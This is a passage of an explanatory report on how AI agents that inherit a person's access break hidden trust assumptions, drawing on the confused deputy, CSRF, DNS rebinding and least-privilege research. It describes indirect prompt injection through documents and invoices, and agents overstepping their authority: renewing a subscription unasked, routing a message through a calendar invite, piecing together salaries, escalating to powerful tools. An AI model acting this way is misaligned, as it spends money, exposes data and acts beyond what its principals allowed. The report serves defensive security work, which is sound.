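# Trust assumptions that fail when an AI agent takes over a person's access, and how far zero trust repairs them

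## What an AI agent takes over when it takes a person's place

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, proposes each step. Ordinary software carries out the step, such as sending an email, changing a record or making a payment, and returns the result so that the model can propose the next one. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools. The term has no settled meaning, as the AI developer Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its reply to the notice, and it covers coding assistants, programs that browse the web and groups of agents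 working together. All of these determine what to do and then do it on somebody's behalf.

An agent that takes over a person's work usually needs that person's position as well. A position is what a person or program holds in an organisation's systems: accounts, network location, open sessions and a role in procedures. (A session is the stretch of time after a login during which a website goes on recognising the user without asking for the password again.)

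At a hypothetical company, an accounts clerk pays the suppliers. Invoices arrive in a mailbox. The clerk compares each one with the purchase order and the supplier's record, enters it in the accounting system and submits the payment. The company now gives this job to an agent. Because the existing setup already works for the clerk, the company hands it to the agent unchanged.

| Part of the position | What the clerk has | What the agent gains |
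|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Logins for the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank's payment page | The power to read, record and pay |
| Network location | A computer on the finance office's network | A route to internal services that outsiders cannot reach |
| Open sessions | A browser that stays logged in all day | Access without a fresh login |
| Role in procedures | The job of looking at an invoice before money leaves | A step that colleagues rely on as a check |

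A trust assumption is something that the people who set up a system took for granted about whoever would use it, and so did not make the system check. For example, an accounting system may let any finance login change a supplier's bank details because the people who set it up expected a clerk to use it, and no clerk had ever changed those details without phoning the supplier first.

In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found broad agreement among replies to the NIST notice that the basic principles of security still apply to agents but need adapting. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a paper from the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, say this is because engineers developed many existing mechanisms for software with a narrow job and largely predictable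 behaviour.

### Who is acting, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorisation determines whether that actor may do a particular thing. People often confuse the two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats them separately because they fail in different ways. A system can identify with certainty which agent sent a request and still be unable to determine whether the agent may make that request for this person and this task.

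Authorisation has several layers. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, use "permission" for a specific operation that a policy allows, "grant" for the part of a user's authority that passes to an agent for a task, and "approval" for a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. The clerk's login carries the permission to submit payments. An instruction to process this month's invoices is a grant, and a manager's signature on an unusually large payment is an approval. Permission for one operation does not include permission for another, so an agent that may read a supplier's contract may have no authority to send it to anyone.

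Zhou and Zhang also warn that a finished task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. A manager who sees that every invoice was paid by Friday can't tell from that how the agent paid them, or whether it exceeded its authority.

Companies have long given accounts to programs, and for most of these programs the gap between what they were allowed to do and what they did caused little harm. Surapani and colleagues describe a conventional service account as running a stable program on resources fixed in advance, so its list of permissions comes fairly close to describing what it will do. An agent works out the operations needed to reach a goal as it goes, choosing tools and responding to what it has just read, so the same list describes only what it could do.

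OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security, compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same invoice workflow. The employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd and decides whether to go on or ask. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent can interpret the invoice and related letters, and can adapt when something is missing.

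Suppose a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and invoice processing may halt without it. An employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager. Conventional software stops because no rule covers the case. An AI agent may infer that renewing the subscription supports its task and try to pay. If the vendor is on the permitted list and the amount is within the limit, every component lets the payment through. But renewal means signing a contract with legal consequences, which nobody asked the agent to do.

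The example is invented, and it makes the employee look more careful than many are, since plenty of clerks would renew a cheap subscription and mention it afterwards. But it shows that the employee held back because of a sense of what the job covers, and the software because of a rule. The payment system restrained neither of them, and once an agent takes over, it is the only thing left that could stop the agent from acting on its inference and spending the money.

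### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The payment system accepts the renewal because the clerk's login carries ambient authority, which is permission that applies automatically to every request an actor makes, whatever the reason for it. *Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. In the Unix operating system, for example, a program asks for a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. Similarly, the agent using the clerk's login never has to state which part of its job a payment belongs to.

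The classic account of the damage this can do is *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the software architect Norm Hardy. It describes a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The staff also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write these to a file in its own system directory. To allow this, they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

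The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. Refusing file names in other directories would have blocked users who had good reasons to send output there. The programmers could not have written a rule against the system directory because its name did not exist yet, and somebody with proper access might well want output in it. A special rule for the billing file would have left every other sensitive file exposed, and the compiler would have needed a change each time someone added one. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added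 the licence. To discover this, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy's explanation is that the compiler "serves two masters". It relied on the user's authority to write the debugging output and on its own licence to write the statistics, but it could not indicate which of the two applied to a given write. The Tymshare incident involved no break-in or leaked password. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority for them.

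The company first tried a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities. But some applications needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file had meanwhile grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred capabilities, objects that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and the user didn't have one.

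Capabilities would help the clerk's agent too, though less than they helped the compiler. A compiler's code fixes which capability goes with which output, whereas an agent uses a language model to make that match each time, based on whatever text is in front of it. If the agent holds one capability for paying suppliers and another for reading mail, it can still pay a supplier because of something it read in the mail.

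### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads some material and treats text in it as an instruction. Older systems try to keep code, which tells the machine what to do, separate from data, which the machine processes. Li and colleagues argue that language models blur this line more severely than any earlier kind of computing, because the user's request and the invoice are both plain text. A model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. In indirect prompt injection, the form that matters most for agents, someone places the instruction in a web page, a document or the output of a tool, and Anthropic notes that the user never sees it. The clerk's mailbox is an obvious route, since anyone can write to it. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem, in which a stranger's text gets the agent to act with the user's authority. Technology Policy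 Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the replies to NIST, describes a consensus among respondents that the indirect form is the leading threat. Some respondents cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time, and several wanted at least one check outside the model.

### Three ways the clerk's agent goes wrong

The agent may simply be mistaken. Anthropic imagines a user who tells an agent to delete the past month's emails and everything that one particular person has sent. The user wants to delete only the messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every message that fits either, which is what the instruction literally says. In the same way, an accounts agent told to pay the invoices that are due and those a certain supplier has sent could pay a disputed bill. The software around the model can also cause mistakes.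 Li and colleagues mention recovery mechanisms that repeat an action after an interruption, which could make the accounts agent pay an invoice twice.

An attacker can manipulate an agent through the text it reads. *After the identity fix* (SC Media, 2026), by the engineer Nik Kale, describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarize a document that contains hidden instructions. Before the session ends, the agent has put the attacker's email address on a customer's account and started a reset of that customer's password. The agent's credentials are all valid and the record of who delegated what to whom is complete, but nobody asked for either action. Kale argues that identity checks establish who is making a request, but not whether anyone wanted it. The weakness also exists in real products. Microsoft listed a prompt injection flaw in Copilot Studio, its tool for building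 agents, in the public register of software flaws. The flaw came to light in April 2026.

An agent may also pursue its task by means nobody authorised, as with the lapsing subscription. Anthropic gives two more examples. In one, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. In the other, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. It has permission to read every document it uses. Anthropic groups these cases with the deleted emails because in all of them an uncompromised agent does harm while acting within its permissions. But the two kinds of case need different precautions, because a clearer instruction would have saved the emails, while no instruction can list every indirect route to a goal.

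Anthropic also argues that US government guidance has no category for such failures, because its definition of a security incident depends on acts "without lawful authority" and the agent arguably had that authority. This is a fair criticism of the older documents, but NIST's January 2026 notice does identify the risk that uncompromised models may threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems. Anthropic's remark that nothing malfunctioned in these cases is harder to accept. A company would still be worried if it found a clerk piecing together colleagues' salaries, even if the clerk had been allowed to open each document.

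In all three situations the login is genuine and the actor is the agent the company installed, so authentication detects nothing wrong. When credentials are stolen, by contrast, somebody copies the agent's password or access token (a string of characters that stands in for a login) and uses it from elsewhere, while the agent itself may be working perfectly. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes this from the confused deputy, in which an authorised agent is put to an unintended use.

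The defences worth buying depend on this distinction. Some tokens work only for a holder who can also prove control of a secret key, which makes a copied token much less useful to a thief. Surapani and colleagues point out that this proof does not show that the model chose an action for an authorised purpose. Theft also changes what the company must do afterwards. OpenAI warns that ending an agent's task may leave a token valid at another service, so switching off the clerk's agent might not stop whoever holds the copy.

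### Three kinds of trust to check

A zero-trust architecture grants no trust based on network location. It authenticates each access request and authorises it against policy.

How much that would help the company depends on what assumptions were built into its systems when the clerk did the job. Some may trust a network address, so they answer anyone who can reach them. For example, the archive of purchase orders may require no password because only computers in the finance office can connect to it, and the agent now runs on one of those computers.

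Others trust a logged-in session and treat whatever arrives during it as something the user meant to send. Browsers keep websites apart, but Li and colleagues observe that when an action crosses from one site to another, the design assumes that a person can assess the risk. When an agent is using the browser, there may be no person watching.

The remaining kind is trust in human conduct, which is the hardest to find because it seldom appears in configuration files. People commonly hold enough access to do serious damage. According to Li and colleagues, this has been tolerable because most users act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter many of the others, and people do things slowly. A clerk who misreads an instruction pays a few wrong invoices in a morning, and a colleague may notice the mistake, but an agent could pay the whole month's invoices in that time.

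## What cross-site request forgery and DNS rebinding teach about hidden trust

Web browsers let strangers act from trusted positions long before AI agents did. A browser holds its user's logins and sits on its user's network, but it also runs code from any page the user opens. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a web page makes a visitor's browser send another site a request that carries the visitor's login. This works because the other site trusts the logged-in session. In DNS rebinding, an attacker changes the address behind a domain name so that a browser lets the attacker's page talk to a private service. This works because the service trusts the browser's network address. Engineers have spent decades repairing both weaknesses, and they left a good record of what they tried and how long it took.

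### Why a valid login did not show intent

When a person logs in with a password, the website gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser sends back with later requests to that site. The site uses the cookie to link each request to that person. Without it, the accounts clerk would have to log in again for every page of the accounting system. Browsers traditionally attached the cookie even when a page on another site had caused the request, because web pages have always been able to link to other sites, show their images and submit forms to them.

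Acting on any request with a valid cookie meant assuming that the user had intended to send it. This was reasonable while most requests came from a person's click and a stray one could do little more than fetch a page. Then people began to bank, shop and read their mail on the web, and stayed logged in to several sites while they browsed others. Pages also began to carry scripts, small programs that could send requests without a click. Cookies had only ever shown whose browser sent a request, not who caused it.

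Suppose the clerk is logged in to the bank's payment page and opens an unrelated page in another tab. If the bank has no defence against CSRF, that page can submit a payment request to it, and the browser adds the clerk's cookie, so the request looks like an ordinary instruction. The bank sends the money even though the stranger behind the page never learns the clerk's password and can't see the bank's reply.

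In *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008) cite a ranking that placed CSRF among the twenty most exploited vulnerabilities of 2007. They put the cost of the domain name, server and certificate an attacker needs at $10. Gmail had a CSRF flaw in late 2007. They recount a story that an attacker used it to divert one man's email and take over his domain name, but add in a footnote that he later repudiated the story.

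The browser is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues describe CSRF this way in *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*, as an attack on the ambient authority that cookies give a browser.

Barth and his co-authors also found login CSRF, a version that most people had overlooked, in which a stranger's page logs the visitor in to an honest site under the stranger's account. A search engine may then save the visitor's searches to a history that the stranger can read, and PayPal may add a credit card the visitor registers to the stranger's account. The site's design assumes that whoever submits a login form wants to use that account.

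An earlier browser tool, RequestRodeo, could not prevent forged logins. Its developers thought of CSRF as "session riding", so they removed cookies from cross-site requests. A forged login needs no existing session, so removing cookies did not stop it. They had described the assumption too narrowly, as trust in a cookie, when sites relied on the user having caused the request.

### What the repairs check

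The most popular early defence was a secret token, an unpredictable value that the bank puts in each form it sends to the clerk's browser. The bank rejects any payment request that comes back without the token. A stranger's page can make the browser send a request to the bank, but it can't read the token in the bank's form, because browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site reading data from another.

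Tokens work well when developers implement them correctly, but Barth and colleagues found that many did not. One protective tool, NoForge, added the token to every link on a page, including links to other websites, so those sites received the secret token whenever someone followed a link to them. Developers also tended to leave login forms unprotected, because before login there is no session to tie the token to.

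A site can instead check where a request came from. Browsers have long sent the Referer header (a header is a labelled line attached to a request), which contains the address of the page that caused the request. But an attacker can make the browser leave it out, so the site has to reject requests without it. This is practical only if honest users' browsers nearly always send the header.

To find out whether they do, Barth and colleagues spent $200 on advertisements in April 2008. Each advertisement made the viewer's browser send test requests to servers in their laboratory, and they collected results from 283,945 displays. The header was missing or wrong for roughly 3% to 11% of users over unencrypted connections, but for only 0.05% to 0.22% over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. Network equipment can't usually alter encrypted traffic, so the difference suggested that such equipment was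 removing the header. The likely motive was privacy, because a full page address can reveal what somebody searched for or the name of a confidential project.

"Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery" proposed a new header, Origin, which names the site that caused a request but leaves out the rest of the page address. If the browser can't determine the site, it sends the value "null", so a server can distinguish this case from an old browser that doesn't support the header. Adding the header to WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, took eight lines of code. Browsers now send it with requests that submit data, and checking it is a standard defence.

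An Origin check doesn't help a site that lets an ordinary link change something, because browsers don't normally send the header when someone follows a link. It also fails when the hostile content is on the site itself. If an attacker runs a script inside the bank's own pages, the script's requests have the correct origin, and it can read the secret token too.

SameSite cookies go further, because they reduce the browser's ambient authority. A site can mark a cookie so that the browser withholds it from requests that other sites cause. The strict setting withholds the cookie even when the user follows a link from another site, so the user appears to be logged out on arrival. The lax setting allows the cookie in that case but withholds it from forms and images on other sites. Chrome made lax the default in 2020, which gave some protection to sites whose owners didn't know about CSRF.

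A "site" here usually covers every address under one registered domain, so a neglected page on a company's marketing server may still send requests that carry the cookie for its payments server. Some services, such as embedded payment forms, need cookies to work across sites, so their owners turn the protection off. The setting also doesn't protect a device that uses no cookies and trusts anyone on the local network.

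Fetch Metadata is a more recent set of headers in which the browser reports whether a request came from the same origin, a related site, an unrelated site or the user directly, for instance by typing an address. The headers also show what the request is for, so a server can refuse to make a payment in response to a request for an image. The server's owner still has to write rules that use this information. Browsers omit these headers on unencrypted connections to other machines, which many old internal services still use.

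These defences give a site better evidence of where a request came from, but they don't show that the user wanted it. Barth and colleagues mention an attack in which a hostile page displays an honest site inside itself and tricks the visitor into pressing one of the honest site's buttons. The click is real and the request comes from the right site, but the visitor thought the button did something else. For a payment, the bank could get more direct evidence of what the customer wants by showing the payee and the amount on a separate device and asking the customer to confirm them.

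At first, each website had to fix the problem itself. Zeller and Felten's *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (2008) described a flaw on the New York Times site, which the newspaper had fixed by October of that year. Web frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build sites, later supplied ready-made tokens. Czeskis and colleagues still ranked CSRF among the top threats on the web in 2013, and Chrome did not change its default until 2020. The repair spread furthest once browser makers could protect a site without its owner doing anything.

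### How a private service came to answer strangers

Private services that answer any computer on their network, as the company's purchase-order archive does on the finance network, were common, and many survive. Mozilla's *LocalNetworkAccess*, a guide for Firefox browser administrators, warns that some devices assume requests from the local network are trusted. This assumption once made sense because a person had to be in the office or connected to its network to reach an office printer, and a firewall (a barrier that filters traffic between networks) kept everyone else out. Preventing the occasional wasted page did not justify the work of giving each printer its own list of users.

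The browser weakened this arrangement by bringing a stranger's code inside the firewall. The same-origin policy was supposed to contain that code. *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2009) defines two items as having the same origin if their web addresses share a scheme (such as "https"), a host name and a port number. A page can generally send requests to another origin but can't read the replies. A stranger's page might therefore be able to send a request to the archive, but it shouldn't be able to read the purchase orders.

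The weakness is in the host name. Computers connect by numerical address, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into these addresses. A name's owner chooses which address it leads to and can change it at any time. In DNS rebinding, the owner first points the name at a server that supplies a page, then at a machine on the visitor's private network. Because the name stays the same, the browser treats the page and the private machine as one origin and lets the page read the machine's replies.

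The attacker owns the name and gives valid answers about it, so nobody has to break into the DNS. DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures for DNS answers, offers no protection because it can confirm that an answer came from the name's owner, and here the owner is the attacker.

Researchers at Princeton found an early form of the problem in 1996. Java, then a new programming language, let web pages include small programs called applets, and an applet was supposed to connect only to the server it came from. According to Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, the software enforced this by looking up the addresses of the applet's original server and of the server it tried to contact, then allowing the connection if the two lists shared an address. The applet chose the second server's name, so an attacker could use a name whose DNS server they controlled and have it return both the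 original server's address and a target's. Dean and colleagues considered the rule sound but thought it was a mistake to enforce it with information from an untrusted DNS server.

Sun, which developed Java, and Netscape, which made the leading browser, issued patches within months. According to the book Securing Java, version 2.01 of Netscape's browser contained the fix. But Dean and colleagues had found a separate flaw that reopened the hole. Java later adopted a stricter rule that let an applet connect only to the numerical address it had come from. The decision no longer depended on the name, at least for that kind of applet.

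The same assumption remained elsewhere. In 2001, researchers described a version of the attack that used ordinary page scripts and a DNS answer that changed over time. By 2007, browsers had a defence against it, and Jackson and colleagues tested how well it worked. Over three nights that April, they ran an advertisement that tried to reach a target server in their own laboratory through the viewer's browser, without requiring a click.

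They counted 50,951 displays and judged 90.6% of the browsers vulnerable to at least one of the weaknesses they had found. They tested only one, in the Flash plug-in for video and games, and it succeeded on 30,636 displays (60.1%). Half of the displays lasted no more than about 32 seconds, but a quarter lasted over four minutes. They calculated that an attacker could temporarily use 100,000 people's network addresses for less than $100. The experiment did not touch anyone's private network, so it shows how many browsers would make the connection but not how many offices had data worth reading.

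### From remembered addresses to a permission prompt

Pinning had failed as a defence. A browser that pins a name keeps using the first numerical address it received, so a later change has no effect. But legitimate sites change addresses too, for example when a server breaks down. Jackson and colleagues checked 336 host names used by popular websites and found that 42% gave more than one address within a day. Browser makers therefore made pins expire quickly or released them when a connection failed. Plug-ins such as Flash and Java also looked up names separately from the browser, so one part could hold the stranger's address while another held the private one.

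The researchers proposed changes in several places. They notified vendors on April 28, 2007, according to the project's web page, Stanford Security Lab's *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (2007). Sun released a fix for Java on October 3 and Adobe released one for Flash on December 3, a little over seven months after the warning. In August the researchers had also published a small program that lets an organisation's own DNS service reject any outside name that resolves to an internal address. This protects every browser that uses the service, but only if the organisation knows which addresses are internal.

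The owner of a private service can also add a check on the Host header, where a browser puts the host name it used to reach the server. During DNS rebinding that is the attacker's name, so the archive could reject any request that doesn't carry its own. Some devices, commonly home routers, can't do this because they have no record of their own host name. The check also depends on the browser to fill in the header correctly. A web page can't alter the Host header, but a program that writes its own requests, including an agent with a general tool for sending network requests, can put any name there.

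Authentication on the private service deals with the assumption more directly. If the archive requires a login, a stranger's page may reach it but still get nothing useful. Browsers store cookies by host name, so during DNS rebinding the browser sends the archive only the cookies it holds for the attacker's host name, which don't include the clerk's login. This protection disappears if the service still uses the manufacturer's default password, as many home routers did when Jackson and colleagues wrote. It also takes more work than a header check, since somebody has to manage the accounts.

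Many owners never did any of this, and browser makers eventually tried to make the browser protect private services. Their first plan, Private Network Access, required a local device to send permission before a public website could contact it. W3C TAG's *Private Network Access (aka CORS-RFC1918)* (2020) records a request for the architecture group of the web's main standards body to review the plan. A printer that nobody has updated for years can't send that permission, and van Ieperen (2026) reports in a Radboud University master's thesis, *Local Network Access Standard*, that the plan ran into several compatibility problems.

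*Intent to Prototype* (Thompson, 2025), a March 2025 message to Chrome's developers, describes the replacement, Local Network Access. The browser would prompt the user whenever a public website tried to contact a device on the local network or a program on the user's own computer. Chao, another engineer on the project, used Hardy's term, calling the browser a "confused deputy" with access to the user's network.

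Chrome 142 introduced the permission in October 2025, nearly thirty years after the Princeton discovery. Version 145 split it in two, one for the local network and one for the user's own machine, according to *Intent to Extend Experiment*, a notice from Chromium, the project that develops Chrome's code. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) set out plans to extend the restrictions to WebSockets, which keep a two-way connection open, in version 147, after delays that the project attributed partly to concerns from businesses. In September, a notice from Chrome (2026) added downloads that continue in the background, starting with version 154.

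Other browsers are adopting the same permission at different speeds. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), Firefox was introducing it gradually on desktop computers between versions 151 and 153, with Android to come later. CyberInsider reported in August 2026 that it was on by default for desktop users in version 153. Safari had not added it by that month, when its developers still listed *Implement Local Network Access* (Reno, 2023) as an open request.

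The permission has gaps. WICG's draft specification, *Local Network Access*, calls the division of addresses into local and public "imperfect and theoretically-unsound". Some organisations use public-looking addresses internally, and unless an administrator marks these as local, the browser won't ask before a website contacts them. Chrome also does not yet check requests from one machine on a local network to another.

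People may also stop reading the prompts. Van Ieperen examined 45,000 websites and found many that contacted local devices, mostly because of bot-detection scripts, developer mistakes or attempts to reach the site's own app. Van Ieperen concludes that the prompts are effective against traditional DNS rebinding, but that so many needless ones could teach users to accept them all. A prompt protects even less if an agent operating the browser answers it.

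Developers still build services on the old assumption. The thesis mentions a DNS rebinding flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI agents to tools and data.

### Four questions to ask of any service

In both cases, a service inferred something about whoever was acting from a signal that used to be reliable. The signal itself didn't change, but it became unreliable as more people became able to produce it. Anyone preparing to install an agent can look for this problem by asking four questions about each service the agent will reach.

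| Question | Website that relied on a cookie | Private service that relied on an address |
|---|---|---|
| What does the service infer about the actor? | The user meant to send this request | The request comes from someone the organisation let onto its network |
| From what signal? | A valid cookie | A connection from inside the network |
| Who else can now produce that signal? | Any page open in the user's browser | Any page open in a browser on the network |
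| What would prove the point directly? | Evidence of which site caused the request and, for serious actions, the user's confirmation of the details | A login to the service itself |

The set of other people who can produce the signal changes, so somebody has to check again whenever something new joins the network. In 1990, a visitor who sat down at an empty desk might have been able to produce it for the purchase-order archive. A few years later, so could the owner of any web page that a finance employee opened. With the agent installed, so can anyone who can send the company an invoice and get the agent to act on its contents.

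The question about proof guards against a different mistake, strengthening a signal that was never evidence of the right thing. Longer passwords would not have stopped CSRF, because the victim's browser was already logged in. Similarly, a more secure login to the accounting system would confirm that a change to a supplier's bank details came from the clerk's account, but not whether anyone had phoned the supplier to check it.

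An agent is in the same position as a browser, since both act with the clerk's access while taking in material from strangers. The owner of a service can also respond to both in the same way, by asking for better evidence without waiting for the browser or the agent to improve. If the archive requires its own login, neither a stranger's web page nor an agent without an account there can get in.

The comparison with browsers works less well for the step between receiving a stranger's material and sending a request. A browser runs a stranger's code under fixed rules. It tracks which site each page came from, so it can put a truthful value in the Origin header. When its makers find a gap in the rules, they can close it for everyone in the next version.

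An agent interprets text from strangers, which may contain prompt injections, so nobody can reliably tell whether a manager's instruction or a line in an invoice led the model to propose a payment. The software around the model can record everything the agent read beforehand, which narrows down the possible causes. But it can't reliably label the source of the agent's decision, as a browser does for a request with the Origin header. Training can make a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, though it doesn't provide the guarantee that a browser rule does.

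The web's defences don't fill this gap. If the agent pays through the bank's website, it opens the bank's real form, which contains the secret token. Its request then carries that token, the clerk's cookie and the correct origin. The bank's CSRF protection can't detect that a sentence in an invoice prompted the payment, because no other website was involved.

Proof that somebody wanted the payment therefore has to reach the bank by a route the agent can't use. The bank could ask the clerk's manager to confirm the payee and the amount on the manager's own phone. An agent following the sentence in the invoice can't give that confirmation, although the sentence may still affect which payment the manager is asked to confirm.

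## List everything the position can reach

Asking those four questions about every service the agent will reach requires a list of those services. The clerk's job description won't provide one, because it covers the clerk's work but not everything the clerk's login can open.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation on every resource that it can cause the surrounding systems to perform, directly or through a credential or tool within its reach. Under this definition, if the clerk has no permission to delete supplier records but can start a monthly clean-up program that deletes them, deletion belongs on the list.

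At the hypothetical company, an inventory might turn up the following.

| What to list | What the clerk turns out to have |
|---|---|
| Accounts | The mailbox, the accounting system and the bank, plus a travel-booking account left over from an earlier job |
| Tokens | A token that lets a spreadsheet add-on read the mailbox |
| Shared credentials | One password for a supplier's website, which the whole finance team uses |
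| Network routes | The purchase-order archive, which answers any computer on the finance network |
| Data | Invoices and orders, but also a shared folder of salary budgets |
| Approval rights | The right to approve colleagues' expenses when their manager is away |

OpenAI recommends also recording who is accountable for the agent, its purpose and which actions it can take in each system. The actions take the most work to establish, since "access to the accounting system" could mean permission to read one invoice or to delete the ledger.

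The company can then apply least privilege, which means giving each actor only the permissions its task needs. A convenient login can grant far more than that. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a programmer connects an agent to GitHub, a website that stores code in repositories, and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The agent needs two read-only tools, but a common type of token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the programmer can open.

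### Why unused permissions matter more for an agent

People use little of the access they have. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint project with the data security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of their permissions and opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. Of these workers, 31% could modify or delete sensitive data.

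Oso counts a permission as one action on one type of resource, such as reading invoices. A worker who can read 500 invoices but reads only one has used that permission in full, so the 96% doesn't include the other 499.

Much of the 96% comes from people who never opened the application. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, though the rest had working logins. Active workers used 17% of their permissions. The agent is replacing somebody who works in the accounting system every day, so 83% unused is a better guide to that system than 96%, which fits the forgotten travel-booking account.

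Both companies profit from alarm about these numbers. Oso sells software that restricts what agents may do, and its chief executive, Graham Neray, wrote in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that excessive access was the hypothesis from the start. The sample came from companies that already buy tools to manage access. Neray says in the press release, *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), that the average company is almost certainly worse. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure it.

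Oso also wrongly presents the study as the first of its kind. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft finding that accounts on cloud computing services used only 1% of their permissions, and a 2022 academic study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. These results make the general pattern credible even if you doubt Oso's exact figure.

Cyera goes too far in claiming that a company can revoke unused access without anyone noticing. If a clerk needs a permission only to close the books each December, logs from March to June would show it as unused. It is safer to check a year of logs and ask the clerk.

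An unused permission poses little risk while a person holds it, partly because people find it tedious to look around. The clerk may never have opened the folder of salary budgets. An agent looking for a missing purchase order could search every folder its login opens, and the budgets would then be part of the material it works from. A stranger's instruction in an invoice can also direct the agent to permissions the clerk never knew about.

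Cyera predicts that agents will use all the access they inherit, but the experimental evidence is mixed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could each do the job, three modest and three more powerful. Six models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks, and one small model, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

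Yang and colleagues also made the modest tools fail temporarily, for instance with a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the tools were simulated, so these figures won't carry over to the clerk's agent. The effect of failure still matters because office software fails often. An agent that uses modest tools in a demonstration may switch to powerful ones when the accounting system keeps timing out.

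### What surveys of agent access can show

Some companies give agents more access than a person doing the same work. In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 70% of 205 security leaders said their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same work (51% said slightly more and 19% significantly more). The respondents were interviewed by telephone in December 2025 and worked at organisations with between 500 and more than 10,000 employees. Teleport, which sells software for controlling access, commissioned the survey from Eleven Market Research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* adds that the respondents were in the United States and that "AI in infrastructure" covered much more than agents, including incident detection and communication between machines.

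In the survey's best-known result, 76% of organisations with "over-privileged" AI reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what the task required. Teleport (2026) said in a press release that excessive access "drives" the higher rate, and Pitts (2026) wrote in *2026 Research*, a post on the company's blog, that least privilege "decreases" it.

The interviews can't establish either claim. For each company, the same person reported both the AI's access and the incidents, at a single point in time. A company that uses AI heavily will probably give it more access and also have more chances for something to go wrong. An incident may also have led a company to check its permissions and discover that they were too broad.

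Only 35% of respondents had a confirmed incident, and another 24% suspected one. If the 70% with extra access had an incident rate of 76% and everyone else had a rate of 17%, the overall rate would be about 58%, close to the 59% for confirmed and suspected cases together. The comparison between the two groups therefore seems to include suspected incidents, and a security chief who already thinks the AI has too much access is more likely to suspect it when something breaks.

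Another result from the same survey shows why it is risky to treat these gaps as causal. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the others. Pitts suggests that the confident organisations have probably deployed more complex systems. That complexity could also explain much of the gap between high and low access.

Two similar surveys have similar limits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions and 47% had had an incident involving an agent in the past year. The same industry body's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), based on 418 online responses from IT and security staff in January 2026, put the incident figure at 65%. Zenity, which sells agent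 security, commissioned the first survey. Token Security, which also sells it, commissioned the second and helped write the questions.

An agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have, so there is a case for removing permissions even without these surveys. But nobody should expect removing permissions to cut incidents by 78%.

### Measuring what the agent could do

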